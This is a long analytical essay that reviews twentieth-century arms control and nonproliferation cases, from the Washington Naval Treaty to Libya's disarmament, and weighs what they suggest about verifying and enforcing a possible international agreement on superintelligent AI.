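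Japan wanted seven tons of capital ships for every ten American tons and accepted six, a difference of 52,500 tons, or one and a half of the largest battleships the treaty allowed. Naval officers on both sides thought this difference might decide a war. In return, the United States promised not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which Maurer considers a substantial advantage for Japan in its own region. The head of the Japanese delegation, Katō Tomosaburō, also saw that a treaty would shrink the American fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

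The Washington Naval Treaty provided for no penalties and no inspectors, though battleships hardly required inspectors. Japan stayed interested in the treaty because it would have fallen much further behind in an unlimited race. This is good evidence for part of the claim that the capabilities required to win a race also make cooperation feasible, since the country most likely to win could use that likelihood to get a treaty.

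But American industry could build a much larger fleet than Congress would pay for. The United States scrapped more ships than anyone else and then neglected the types the treaty did not limit. According to the official history, its real strength later fell almost to four, against five for Britain and three for Japan. The American threat to win a naval race was therefore partly a bluff, and the treaty let Washington avoid finding out whether Japan would call it.

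Codebreaking can do little when governments want different things, as two later conferences show. At Geneva in 1927, the British could read the main American and Japanese codes, while Yardley's office contributed nothing. The talks still collapsed, mostly because Britain wanted more cruisers than Washington would match. At London in 1930, the British could apparently read every other delegation's messages. They got a treaty, but Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald had conceded much of what the Americans wanted before the conference began. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the naval treaties, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936 with nobody able to enforce them.

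### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–49

From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. This is the closest historical parallel to one state alone having ASI. On 14 June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb. It would inspect all countries, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had.

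Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that the parties first ban the bomb and destroy all existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. Baruch's timetable would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and abandon its own project while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have disarmed without being able to tell whether the Soviet Union had a project. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further.

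American intelligence failed to predict when the Soviet Union would get an atomic bomb. In July 1948 the CIA thought it remotely possible that the Soviet Union would have one by mid-1950, but that it would most probably get one in mid-1953. The first Soviet test took place on 29 August 1949. A CIA memorandum of 20 September still gave the old dates, although on 3 September an American aircraft had collected radioactive dust from the explosion.

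Yet American intelligence learned a great deal about other Soviet activities. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) describes a project called Wringer, which interviewed more than 300,000 people returning from the Soviet Union, including prisoners of war and German scientists. Their reports helped the Air Force map factories and military bases that it might bomb. An ex-prisoner could describe an airfield he had helped to build, but he was unlikely to know how much plutonium a secret reactor had made. Similarly, a government watching a rival's AI programme might know where all the data centres were and still misjudge by years when the rival would build ASI.

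The Soviet Union learned the design of the American bomb from Klaus Fuchs and other spies inside the Manhattan Project. Although it was behind, it knew more about the American programme than the United States knew about the Soviet one, and that helped it catch up.

The United States also had limited enforcement power despite its atomic monopoly. It had nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and about 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon concluded that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not by themselves make the Soviet Union surrender. Soviet forces could have overrun much of Western Europe in the meantime.

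Defenders of the overlap claim can fairly say that the United States got neither a victory nor an agreement because it lacked the abilities that both require. It could not find the Soviet project, and could not have stopped it without a terrible war. But better intelligence alone would not have settled the dispute over who had to give up the bomb first. Baruch was asking Moscow to trust a country that was far ahead and meant to stay ahead until it was satisfied, an early form of the commitment problem.

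### The nuclear test ban, 1958–63

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and agreed that about 180 monitoring stations could detect most nuclear explosions. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that autumn and began negotiating a permanent ban. New data soon suggested that small underground explosions would be harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the scientists had thought. American researchers also worked out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed.

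By early 1963 one of the two sides' main disagreements had narrowed to how many on-site inspections to allow each year. Nikita Khrushchev offered three, and Washington wanted seven. Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would spy. Daley points out that both figures were political judgments about how much uncertainty each government could tolerate, and that neither came from a technical expert.

A hypothetical example shows how much the difference between three and seven inspections might have mattered. Suppose that instruments recorded 100 unexplained tremors in the Soviet Union each year and that ten of them were secret tests. If inspectors chose sites at random, three inspections would have a 27% chance of catching at least one test, and seven would have a 53% chance. If only one tremor was a secret test, the chances would be just 3% and 7%. Inspectors would do better by going to the most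 suspicious sites, but even seven visits could not rule out a single small test. Either number of inspections could therefore be acceptable to someone who worried about a long series of tests, but not to someone who worried about any test at all.

Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of the subject, describes how American politicians used this uncertainty. Opponents of the ban assumed that cheating in a cavity would be easy and argued that even a slight chance of it was unacceptable. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity unnoticed and what the cheater would lose if caught. The dispute could not be resolved scientifically because nobody had settled how much risk was acceptable.

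On 5 August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, the only kind that would have required inspectors on the other side's territory. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but both superpowers carried out most of their nuclear tests after signing it.

A similar compromise on AI might ban the giant training runs that need a visible data centre and allow small experiments. Governments would find it easier to sign than a complete ban on ASI research, and developers would shift their efforts to whatever it permitted. Nuclear testing also offers a precedent for developing verification methods early. In 1976, long before a comprehensive test ban was politically possible, an international group of scientists began two decades of work developing and testing methods that the treaty's drafters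 later adopted. Daley warns that AI is moving too fast for a 20-year effort, and recommends short cycles of testing that the parties can keep revising.

### SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1972

Satellites made it possible to limit weapons deep inside a rival's territory without sending anyone there. From the summer of 1960, American Corona satellites could photograph the whole Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union had its own spy satellites from 1962. On 26 May 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements that relied on these satellites.

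The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two missile defence sites each, with no more than 100 interceptors per site. Two years later they reduced this to one site each. The Interim Agreement, also signed in 1972, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The United States had 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union about 1,600. The negotiators limited launchers because satellites could photograph silos but could not find every missile stored in a warehouse.

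In both agreements each party promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification, such as satellites, and not to deliberately conceal things in ways that made verification harder. The Soviet Union could not lawfully blind an American satellite monitoring the treaty, or build a roof over its silos to block its view. The parties also set up a joint commission where officials could raise suspicions in private.

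The limits did not cover the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites could not see. During the 1970s both countries deployed missiles that carried several warheads, each able to hit a different target. The number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled that decade, while the number of launchers hardly changed. Kieninger concludes in *The Nixon Administration, the MIRV-Mistake, and the SALT Negotiations* that SALT I was a milestone in relations between the two countries but also spurred the arms race. A limit on chips or training runs could have the same fault if it pushed developers to compete on algorithms, which are even harder to see.

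Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could force the other to comply with arms control agreements, and neither had much prospect of winning a nuclear war. Each could respond to cheating by building more weapons of its own. That was enough to sustain limits on launchers, because a country would have had to build hundreds of silos in secret to change the balance.

### The Biological Weapons Convention, 1972

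On 10 April 1972, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a convention that banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It did not provide for inspections. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969, partly because a country with nuclear weapons had little use for biological ones. Since the convention required the United States to give up nothing new, it did not insist on verification.

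The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people at its height. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. In April 1979 a military facility in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, killing at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but they couldn't prove it from satellite pictures of the buildings.

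Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director who defected to Britain in 1989, was the first senior insider to expose the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. That no senior insider exposed it sooner is a serious warning for anyone who plans to rely on whistleblowers. A workforce that large gives a secret many chances to leak, but frightened people do not decide independently whether to speak, and many of the staff knew only their own part of the work. A treaty could do better by giving employees a safe way to talk to inspectors, which nobody at Biopreparat had.

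Biology is also difficult to inspect. Daley cites Vaynman and Volpe's example of a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon in a building full of legitimate commercial secrets. Later talks on an inspection system broke down, partly over protecting those secrets and partly over export controls and research on defences. The convention still has no permanent verification system.

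### The Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983–89

In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new radars for early warning of missile attacks only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, because a radar deep inland could help run a nationwide missile defence. This one was hundreds of kilometres from the border and faced across Siberia. In January 1984 President Ronald Reagan told Congress that it almost certainly violated the treaty.

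The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. The two sides argued about it for years in their joint commission. In 1987 Moscow let a group of American congressmen look around the unfinished site, and later that year it stopped construction. The United States would not conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons until the Soviet Union dealt with the radar. In October 1989, six years after the radar was discovered, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted it broke the treaty, and the Soviet Union dismantled it.

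The monitoring had worked, since nobody disputed that the radar was there. Agreeing on what it was for and getting the Soviet Union to remove it took six years. American hawks thought the Soviet Union was preparing to break out of the treaty with a nationwide defence. According to later Soviet accounts, it was an early-warning radar that planners had put in the wrong place because a lawful site further north would have cost more. If so, the violation was real but its purpose was less alarming than Washington feared.

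The six-year delay was tolerable because the unfinished radar was useless and a nationwide defence would have taken many more years to build. A dispute over a suspicious data centre could not safely last that long, so an AI treaty would need a way to stop the disputed work while the parties argued.

### The INF Treaty, 1987

Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American.

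Inspectors counted the missiles at the start and watched their destruction. They could also visit at short notice 20 times a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the five after that. Each country stationed resident inspectors outside one of the other's factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. The inspectors at Votkinsk used the sensor that could tell a banned missile from a permitted one without revealing its design.

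A complete ban made verification easier. Inspectors who found a single banned missile after 1991 would have proved a violation, whereas under a cap of, say, 100 missiles, they would have had to find and count more than 100. A ban on ASI has the same advantage over a limit on the pace of development, provided that inspectors can recognise a forbidden project.

Satellites and inspectors also worked together. For the first few years, the United States could ask the Soviet Union to open the garage roofs at a base for its permitted SS-25 mobile missiles and leave the missiles in view. The Soviet crews had six hours to comply. The United States could then check by satellite that the garages contained no banned missiles, which it could not have done without Soviet cooperation.

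This treaty offers some support for building up a lead before negotiating. In 1983 NATO began to deploy new American missiles in Europe, some of which could reach targets in the western Soviet Union within minutes. The Soviet negotiators walked out, but they came back in 1985 and eventually gave up more than twice as many missiles as the Americans did. The deployment seems to have improved the terms for the United States. But the United States had to destroy the new missiles too, and Gorbachev was an unusual Soviet leader who wanted to cut military spending. Maurer reports that some observers attribute his concessions to his weak position at home. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of violating it.

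### Arms control as competition

A treaty can also be a way to compete. Maurer distinguishes three purposes of arms control: disarmament, stability and advantage. Those who seek advantage want to restrict the weapons in which a rival is strong and leave room for their own country's strengths. He argues that successful agreements have often served several purposes at once, and that the ABM Treaty eventually served all three.

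In March 1969 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird proposed a missile defence system called Safeguard, with 12 major sites. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought that American electronics and computing would eventually produce far better defences than the Soviet Union could build. But Congress was hostile, and in August the Senate split 50–50 on the first stage, so Vice President Spiro Agnew cast the deciding vote. Laird and Packard concluded that the United States would not get its 12 sites soon, and they began to favour a treaty that would limit the Soviet Union to two, the number that Congress would fund. The State Department wanted strict limits because it considered missile defences dangerous. The two groups therefore agreed on a proposal in April 1970, and the Soviet Union quickly accepted the principle of low limits.

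Laird and Packard regretted this when the Senate seemed willing to pay for more. In 1971 the Pentagon demanded four American sites for every Soviet one. Later it wanted to put thousands of interceptors around American missile silos while the Soviet Union kept a single site at Moscow. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger decided that the Soviet Union would accept only equality.

The Pentagon still got much of what it wanted. The treaty allowed research, some testing and a small working system, and it let either party withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. Officials who preferred a complete ban had pointed out that it would be easier to verify, because any component test would violate it. Laird and Packard were willing to accept a higher risk of Soviet cheating to keep the option of building a better American system later. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002 to build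 missile defences.

Green's *The Revolution that Failed* extends this reading to American nuclear policy in the 1970s. Green argues that Washington sought military advantages throughout the SALT talks, which achieved little more than very high numerical limits, with the ABM Treaty as a possible exception. The agreements shifted the race from the number of weapons, where Congress made it hard for the United States to compete, to their quality, where American technology was ahead. In one conversation Green found in the archives, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told his British counterpart that cruise missiles were attractive partly because they "increase the problems of verification".

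Other scholars dispute how much Green's evidence proves. Green's book mainly argues against the theory that nuclear weapons make further competition pointless once each side can survive an attack and retaliate. Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, objects that the book attacks a straw man. Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues (2021), in *Roundtable XXIII-11*, mostly praise the book, but Fiona Cunningham finds little sign that American leaders had worked out how a better arsenal would help them in a crisis if the Soviet Union could still destroy several cities.

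This history complicates the overlap claim, because a government that has everything it needs to make an agreement work may still use the agreement to improve its chance of winning. If the United States thought it had the best algorithms, it might gladly sign a cap on computing power, insist on the right to continue research, and plan to withdraw once it was far enough ahead. A rival that suspected this would want the treaty to cover research too, which inspectors would find hardest to check.

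### Tracking Soviet submarines and mobile missiles

While diplomats negotiated limits on launchers, American forces were learning how to find and destroy the weapons the Soviet Union would need to retaliate. Most experts at the time believed submarines and mobile missiles were almost impossible to find. Long and Green argue that the United States was far better at finding them than those experts realised.

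The US Navy laid a network of underwater microphones, called SOSUS, that could detect submarines hundreds of miles away. Early Soviet missile submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get within range of the United States. SOSUS located them approximately, and a quiet American submarine then found and followed them, sometimes for a whole patrol. In 1970 alone, at least three American submarines collided with the Soviet submarines they were following. An unnamed former intelligence official told Green and a co-author that in the 1970s the United States could have destroyed every Soviet missile submarine at sea "on a signal".

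The Soviet Union responded by building submarines with longer-range missiles, which could stay in protected waters near home. The Americans tried to track those too, with new sonar and, reportedly, taps on Soviet undersea cables. *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005) confirms that the US Navy's strategy in the 1980s explicitly targeted Soviet missile submarines to put pressure on the Kremlin in a crisis or early in a war.

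Mobile missiles were the next problem. In July 1985, four months after the start of the Geneva talks that led to the INF Treaty, a presidential directive called for an urgent programme to attack mobile targets. According to an official history, the standard was to destroy at least 50–75% of the Soviet force. American agencies tried to locate the missiles from their crews' radio messages and spent heavily on a stealthy drone to follow them. They cancelled the drone after the Cold War ended.

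It is hard to say how well all this would have worked, partly because many of the files on mobile missiles are still secret. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, notes how often Long and Green have to rely on words such as "likely" and "suggestive". Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have succeeded at any particular time. In the discussion by Talmadge and colleagues, Charles Glaser points out that when Soviet submarines were most vulnerable, Soviet missiles in silos were still safe. Green agrees that the nuclear stalemate lasted throughout the Cold War. Even the official standard for mobile missiles implied a stalemate, because a strike that destroyed 75% of 200 missiles would leave 50 to fire back.

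The programmes do support one part of the overlap claim, since the same tools often served both war planning and verification. War planners used Corona's pictures to choose targets, and treaty negotiators later used them to count silos. A Soviet official could not ensure that the Americans used a photograph only for counting. When Soviet crews opened their garage roofs, they helped the United States verify a treaty while its military was looking for ways to destroy the missiles inside.

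The tracking did not prevent agreements, perhaps because Soviet leaders believed that enough of their weapons would survive. A spy ring in the US Navy had given them some idea of the danger to their submarines, and they had time to move the submarines and build mobile missiles. A government whose rival was about to build ASI might not have time to respond.

### How the cases answer the four questions

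None of these governments could verify compliance, know more than its rival, enforce its terms and win all at once. The cases therefore test parts of the overlap claim but not its strongest prediction, that a state with all of these abilities could make an agreement work. The answers below are judgments, and those about what each side knew are the least certain.

| Case | Could each side verify? | Did one side know much more? | Could anyone enforce? | Was victory within reach? | Result |
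|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Conference, 1921–22 | Yes, for battleships | The United States, about Japan's bargaining position | Only by building more ships | The United States could have won a building race, but Congress did not want to pay for it | A treaty that limited battleships until 1936 |
| Nuclear monopoly, 1945–49 | No | The Soviet Union, about the bomb | Not without a major war | Doubtful | No agreement and no victory |
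| Test ban, 1958–63 | Yes, except for small underground tests | Neither by enough to settle the dispute | Only by resuming tests | No | A ban that left out underground tests |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | Yes for launchers, no for warheads | The United States, about submarines at sea | Only by building more weapons | No | Limits on launchers and defences, but many more warheads |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No | The Soviet Union, which hid its own programme | No | No | A huge secret violation |
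| Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983–89 | Yes, though the two sides disputed its purpose | The Soviet Union, about what the radar was for | Slowly, by withholding a new treaty | No | The Soviet Union admitted the violation and dismantled the radar |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Yes, with inspectors | The United States probably had some advantage | Only by bringing the missiles back | No | Both sides destroyed all their declared missiles of the banned types |

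## Nuclear nonproliferation: strong enforcers and weaker targets

The United States could not have disarmed the Soviet Union by force, but most of the other countries it has tried to keep from getting nuclear weapons were much weaker. American satellites and spies could see much of what they were building, and American aircraft could have bombed it. If superior intelligence-gathering and force are enough to make an agreement work, these should have been the easy cases. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes, but North Korea built a bomb. The rulers of Iraq and Libya disarmed and later lost power in wars in which American forces fought them.

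The same four questions apply here, but victory now means that the target never gets the bomb. The reason restraint failed also matters. Other governments may have missed the programme (detection), been unable or unwilling to stop it (enforcement), or left the target believing it would suffer even if it complied (assurance).

### The treaty and its inspectors

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force in 1970. It allows the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) to keep their weapons. In return, they have promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

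Members without nuclear weapons must also accept safeguards, under which the IAEA audits their nuclear material. A government declares what it has, and inspectors weigh and sample it, seal containers, install cameras and compare the results with the plant's records. They try to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, which is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 8 kg of plutonium. For material nearly ready for use in a weapon, they aim to detect a loss within about a month. Accounting alone cannot always achieve this. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, a loss of 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, could fall within the measurement error.

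For two decades, inspectors mostly checked what governments had declared. After learning in 1991 how much Iraq had hidden, the IAEA drew up an Additional Protocol that lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and test dust for traces of nuclear material. Countries can decline to adopt it. The IAEA cannot punish violators, but it can report them to the UN Security Council, where each of the five recognised nuclear powers has a veto. A country can also leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice if it decides that its "supreme interests" are at stake.

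### How two rivals policed everyone else

Many countries accepted these unequal terms willingly, but some had to be pressured. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) argues that the treaty could work only because the two superpowers colluded to coerce the reluctant countries. This coercion was practical only because most countries complied voluntarily.

Maddux (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*, explains that the superpowers colluded partly to share the burden of enforcement and partly so that neither could exploit the other. If the United States had stopped South Korea from building a bomb while the Soviet Union helped North Korea build one, the United States would have used its own resources to weaken its ally. Each superpower was therefore willing to restrain its allies if the other did too, which made their situation a trust dilemma.

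The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against South Africa's nuclear program in August 1977. A Soviet satellite photographed what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert, and Moscow told Washington. American intelligence confirmed the finding, and several Western governments pressed South Africa to abandon the site. South Africa did so, but went on to build bombs in secret.

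Coe and Vaynman trace the collusion to the superpowers' early experience of new nuclear powers disrupting their alliances. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, a contributor to Maddux's forum, thinks Coe and Vaynman pay too little attention to the wider Cold War. He gives more weight to Soviet fears of a West German bomb and to growing nuclear parity, which made both superpowers want to stabilise Europe. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, comes closer to the collusion account, arguing that the superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance.

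In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Coe and Vaynman infer from their theory that the Non-Proliferation Treaty substantially reduced proliferation, contrary to earlier studies. Many countries without nuclear weapons never wanted them, so the low number alone is weak evidence that the treaty worked. But the United States and the Soviet Union were able to enforce rules on third countries while competing with each other. This is a useful precedent for how Washington and Beijing might deal with a third country's ASI project, though the superpowers did not have to give up their own nuclear weapons first.

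### Why some deals come early and others late

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models a state that is trying to build a bomb and a second state that can see its progress only imperfectly. Without a deal, the observer waits until a bomb seems imminent, then attacks. If the builder gets its bomb before the attack, the observer has to accept a worse settlement rather than fight, because its chances in a war have fallen.

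Luck can decide whether the builder gets a bomb before the observer attacks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the programme needs one more breakthrough, which has a 5% chance of coming in any month, and that the observer has a 20% chance each month of learning how close the programme is. If the observer attacks as soon as it finds out, the builder still gets its bomb first about 21% of the time. Doubling the observer's monthly chance of finding out to 40% reduces this to 12% but raises the chance of war from 79% to 88%. The observer may also overestimate the programme's progress and attack unnecessarily, which Bas and Coe call a "mistaken" preventive war.

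Better intelligence therefore does not bring peace without a deal. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* similarly concludes from the model that better intelligence, sabotage or strike forces may discourage some states from building nuclear weapons but encourage others.

In a second paper, published in 2018, Bas and Coe find that the two states can make a deal only if they would otherwise face a costly conflict, and that they are most likely to make one when the programme is either rudimentary or close to success. A much simpler version with invented numbers shows why a deal is harder between those stages. The builder will stop if the reward for stopping plus the punishment it would avoid is worth at least as much as what it would gain by continuing. The observer will give a reward of up to 25 to avoid a conflict.

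| Stage of the programme | Gain from continuing | Punishment the observer would carry out | Reward needed | Deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 15 | Sanctions, worth 10 | 5 | Yes |
| Middle | 40 | Sanctions, worth 10 | 30 | No |
| Late | 70 | War, worth 50 | 20 | Yes |

In the middle stage, sanctions are no longer enough, but a threat of war is not credible until the late stage because the observer would rather wait than fight. A builder that expects to be offered a reward of 20 in the late stage will refuse 5 in the early stage.

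*Bargaining over the Bomb* (Spaniel 2019) explains why a deal in which a stronger state gives a weaker one concessions for not building nuclear weapons can last. If the concessions stop, the weaker state starts building, so both have a reason to continue. No concessions are necessary if the weaker state expects that building would provoke a preventive war, because then it will not build.

### South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s

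In the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew one of its two divisions from South Korea, President Park Chung Hee secretly began working towards a nuclear bomb. He planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. By early 1975, American officials had worked out what the plant was for. They warned that South Korea could lose American financing for a power reactor, and later that its whole relationship with the United States was at risk. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975 and cancelled the French plant in January 1976.

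Taiwan had a research reactor from Canada, similar to the one that had produced plutonium for India's 1974 test. Under American pressure, the government promised in 1976 not to extract plutonium, and the next year it shut the reactor down for a time. But it later resumed secret work. Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, was reporting to the CIA, and in January 1988 he defected to the United States. Washington then made Taiwan close the reactor for good.

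These cases are good evidence for the overlap claim. American intelligence could see what both countries were doing, and the United States could punish them severely without using military force. Both programmes were also at an early stage, when Bas and Coe's model suggests that lesser threats can be enough.

The threat also came with a believable assurance that South Korea and Taiwan could keep the American protection they depended on if they complied. Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* finds a similar pattern in West Germany between 1954 and 1969, and argues that a protector may have to threaten to abandon an ally as well as promise to defend it. The United States cannot threaten China with abandonment, because China does not rely on American protection.

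Both governments could also stop without admitting that they had wanted a bomb, since they had always described their work as peaceful. Pauly (2021) argues in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that governments caught cheating are more likely to comply if they can deny having cheated. AI offers at least as much room for denial, because a government could say that a suspicious training run was for a commercial product and then quietly end it. The drawback is that a programme a government never admitted to having is easier to restart. Taiwan did restart its programme, and the United States needed a spy near the top of the institute to find out.

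### South Africa's verified disarmament

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and began a seventh. In 1989 President F. W. de Klerk decided to give them up. Workers dismantled them before the country joined the NPT in July 1991, and de Klerk first revealed in March 1993 that they had existed.

Inspectors therefore had to verify a disarmament they had not seen. They went through years of operating records from the enrichment plant, estimated how much bomb-grade uranium it could have made, and compared that with the amount South Africa still had. The government had destroyed many documents about the weapons themselves, but it let inspectors go wherever they asked and talk to former staff. The IAEA found no sign that South Africa had kept anything back.

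South Africa's disarmament is the strongest evidence that inspectors can verify even a formerly secret programme, but it is much weaker evidence about enforcement. Sanctions had isolated the country, but it disarmed mainly because the Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving Angola and apartheid was near its end. Its leaders no longer saw much use for nuclear weapons and wanted outsiders to believe that the weapons were gone, so they gave inspectors more help than foreign intelligence and force could have.

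### The attack on China that never came

In 1963 the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons and China had none. That July Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept an American attack on it. Khrushchev was not interested. American officials also considered sabotage, landing agents from Taiwan, and air strikes without Soviet help.

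A State Department study in April 1964 advised against attacking China's nuclear facilities. It argued that a Chinese bomb would not greatly change the balance of power, and that bombing might miss some facilities and would probably only delay the programme. On 15 September, President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China tested one on 16 October.

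American intelligence analysts spotted the Chinese test site and predicted that a test might be near. But they expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium, and were surprised when the fallout showed that it had used enriched uranium. They had underestimated the plant that enriched the uranium, so an attack planned on their estimates might have left an important part of the programme intact.

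The main failure was enforcement. The United States had the weapons to attack China, but its leaders decided that risking a war was worse than letting China build the bomb. Johnson might have been more willing to fight over a decisive weapon, as advocates of racing can argue, but he was considering an attack on a country that could not strike an American city. A president considering an attack on China's data centres today would face hundreds of Chinese nuclear warheads.

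### Iraq: disarmed, then invaded

Iraq shows that a state can escape detection, and that it can later disarm and still fail to convince its enemies that it has. After Israel bombed the country's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein responded with a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work took place at a research centre that IAEA inspectors regularly visited, but they saw only what Iraq had declared.

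After Iraq's defeat in 1991, UN inspectors found and dismantled its nuclear programme. They had the authority to go almost anywhere, and the Security Council kept severe sanctions in place to make Iraq cooperate. But the sanctions also gave Iraq less assurance that it could benefit from complying. In 1997 US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. The next year Congress made it American policy to support removing Saddam from power. Saddam already feared that inspectors were spying on him, and now he had even less reason to cooperate.

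Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, after four years away. By March 2003 they had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, but the United States invaded that month. A team of more than a thousand people then searched the country, questioned its scientists, and concluded in 2004 that the programme had ended in 1991.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq supports the idea that a conqueror can verify things that an equal cannot. It also fits Bas and Coe's description of a mistaken preventive war. Saddam knew whether he had a nuclear programme and George W. Bush did not, even though the United States had far better intelligence services than Iraq.

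North Korea argued that Iraq had made a fatal error by allowing intrusive inspections, according to an article published by the Arms Control Association.

### North Korea: caught in 1992, armed by 2006

Inspectors first arrived in North Korea in 1992 to check its declaration. The government said it had extracted less than 100 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The mixture of isotopes in the inspectors' samples did not match this account and suggested that it had extracted plutonium several times. In early 1993, the IAEA asked to inspect two sites that appeared to hold waste from the extraction, and the United States supported the request with satellite photographs. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT.

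Detection had worked well, but enforcement was much harder. The Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor complex at Yongbyon in 1994. North Korea could deter the attack without a nuclear weapon, because its artillery could hit Seoul and a war might have killed hundreds of thousands of people.

The two countries reached a deal that October. North Korea froze its plutonium programme under inspection, and the United States promised heating oil and arranged for two power reactors. The agreement resembles Bas and Coe's late deal, backed by a serious threat of war and a large reward. Inspectors confirmed that the freeze at Yongbyon held for eight years. But construction of the power reactors fell far behind schedule, and North Korea secretly bought equipment to enrich uranium.

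The deal collapsed after American officials confronted North Korea about the equipment in October 2002. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted the reactor and left the NPT. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

American assurances had been weak as well. Earlier in 2002, Bush had named North Korea, Iraq and Iran as members of an "axis of evil", and the United States invaded Iraq a year later. North Korea might not have kept its promise even if it had felt safer, since it was already cheating. Once the deal had failed, the United States was no more willing to start a war with North Korea than it had been in 1994.

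### Libya: a bargain that lasted seven years

Libya joined the NPT in 1975 but later bought centrifuges and a bomb design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. British and American spies had infiltrated the network. In March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, Muammar Qaddafi's son Saif told British intelligence that his father wanted to discuss Libya's weapons in exchange for assurances that the United States would not try to topple the government. In October, American and British officials arranged for a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya to be diverted and searched. Libya announced in December that it would give up its programme, and within weeks American aircraft were taking away the most sensitive equipment.

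Libya had been trying to improve its relations with the West since the 1990s, so it is hard to say how much the war in Iraq influenced its decision to disarm. Qaddafi had reason to fear an attack, but he also needed to believe that disarming would prevent one. For several years it seemed to, and the United States ended most of its sanctions and restored diplomatic relations.

In February 2011 Libyans rose against Qaddafi, and his forces began to crush the revolt. The Security Council authorised military action to protect civilians, and NATO's air campaign helped the rebels win. The rebels killed Qaddafi that October. North Korea's foreign ministry had said in March that the disarmament deal had been a way to disarm Libya before attacking it.

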